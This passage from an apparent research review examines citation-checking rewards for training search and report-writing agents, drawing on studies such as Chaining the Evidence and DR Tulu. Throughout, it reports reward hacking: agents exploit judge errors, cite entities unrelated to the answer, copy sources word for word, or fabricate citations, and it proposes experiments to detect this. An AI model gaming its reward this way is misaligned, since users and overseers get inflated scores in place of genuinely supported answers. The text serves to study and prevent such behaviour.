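The clearest comparison of rewards with and without citation checks comes from Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*. They trained search agents on questions that require several linked facts. One version earned a reward only for the right final answer. The other could earn up to 30% of its reward for the supporting facts. For each fact, a judge (DeepSeek-V3.2) checked three things:

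1. The final response names the people, places or things involved.
2. The cited pages support the fact.
3. The fact connects to the answer through other supported facts.

Only agents with the right answer could earn the extra credit. The judge also read at most 20 cited pages, so that an agent could not raise its score by citing huge numbers of them.

The table shows results for the larger agent, with 30 billion parameters. The columns on pages and facts cover questions that every version answered correctly from BrowseComp, a difficult search benchmark. Each question had about ten facts. The accuracy column covers the whole benchmark, where the agents could use twice as much working text as in training.

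| Training | Pages cited | Facts supported | Facts supported and connected | Accuracy on BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.8 | 6.2 | 4.5 | 20.5% |
| Reward for the answer only | 3.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 | 18.9% |
| Reward for the answer and supporting facts | 4.3 | 6.6 | 5.2 | 24.8% |

Rewarding only the answer made the agent support fewer facts, apparently because it learned to stop once it had a likely answer. The added reward reversed this. Accuracy also rose, and a different judge measured it against known answers, so the improvement wasn't limited to the training judge's score.

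The evidence on whether the cited pages support the facts is weaker. People agreed with the judge on 95.1% of 164 facts, but all came from the agent before reinforcement learning. During training, the agent might have learned to exploit judge errors that were rare in that sample. The trained agent also cited more pages, and the judge compared each fact with all of them together, so the table doesn't show that individual citations became more accurate.

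When the reward left out the third check, the agents learned to exploit it by finding things that fitted single facts but had nothing to do with the answer. The smaller agent's accuracy on BrowseComp was 15.1% without that check and 17.5% with all three.

### Better citations from a mixed reward

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, report a larger improvement in citations. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write research reports, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. On a benchmark of scientific questions, reinforcement learning raised citation precision, roughly the share of citations that support their claims, from 65.3% to 90.5%. It also raised citation recall, the share of claims with support, from 51.6% to 71.6%.

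Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the benchmark, so the model can't have gained only by exploiting quirks unique to GPT-4.1-mini. Most likely, its sources now support its claims somewhat better. But two LLM judges can share a weakness, such as accepting a source that is on the right subject but lacks the claimed fact.

It is also unclear how much the citation reward contributed. In the main run, it was active only for the first 650 training steps. Shao and colleagues split a run at step 650 and continued both branches to step 1,300, one with the citation reward and one without. On the scientific benchmark, the branch without the reward scored 86.7 and the branch with it scored 86.4. Citation precision and recall make up half of that score, so dropping the reward probably did little harm to citations. However, both branches had already trained with the reward, so the comparison can't show how a model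 trained without it from the start would perform.

An answer can also be worse despite having better support. Shao and colleagues note that a model can maximize citation precision by copying the retrieved text word for word. A support check would correctly pass the copied sentences, even if they answered the question poorly. To counter such tricks, they have a second model regularly compare the answers produced in training and write new criteria that penalize any tricks it finds.

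### How accurate the training judge has to be

Leung and colleagues point to earlier evidence that a model can improve a lot even when a weak supervisor gives it imperfect signals. When Shao and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, the model they had started from, as the judge, their model's average score across four benchmarks rose by 4.4 points in 1,000 steps, compared with 5.7 points with GPT models as judges.

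A more accurate judge doesn't always produce a better model either. Zhang, Li and colleagues compared GPT-OSS-20B grading criteria as true or false with the same model grading them from 0 to 10. With the scale, its verdicts matched those of three stronger models less often in all four settings, but models trained with the scale did better in seven of eight comparisons. This is probably because the scale produced fewer ties. GRPO trains a model on the differences in reward within a group of answers, so the model learns nothing from a group whose answers all earn the same reward. These tests covered medical and scientific questions, not citations.

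A high training reward is therefore weak evidence that a model is good. Shao and colleagues compared a model that skipped the initial fine-tuning with one that had it. The model that skipped it earned more reward in training but did much worse on the benchmarks. The researchers suggest that this model may have learned to satisfy GPT-4.1-mini's preferences. Within a single run, however, higher rewards usually went with better benchmark results.

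### Separating better support from a better score

A judge's errors distort the support rate it measures, and training can make those errors more common. Suppose half the claims have support, and the judge wrongly accepts 10% of unsupported claims and wrongly rejects 10% of supported ones. The measured support rate is then 50%. If the model learns to write unsupported claims that the judge accepts half the time, the measured rate rises to 70%, although the true rate is still 50%.

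To detect this, researchers could start several training runs from the same model, with the same questions and prompts, and change only the reward:

- no credit for citations
- credit for any citation
- credit only for citations that pass existence and support checks
- the same checks, with a penalty for fabrication

If fabrication rose more when the reward gave credit for any citation than when it gave none, the reward would be a cause. The prompts would be identical, so instruction-following couldn't explain the difference. Naboulsi's study didn't vary the reward in this way.

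At regular intervals, people who didn't know which run an answer came from would open the cited sources and check a sample of claims. If both they and the training judge found a larger share of claims supported over time, the citations would have improved. If only the judge did, the model would have learned to exploit the judge's errors. The reviewers would also need to count the correct claims in each answer and look for copied text, because a model can raise the share of supported claims by saying less or by copying its sources.
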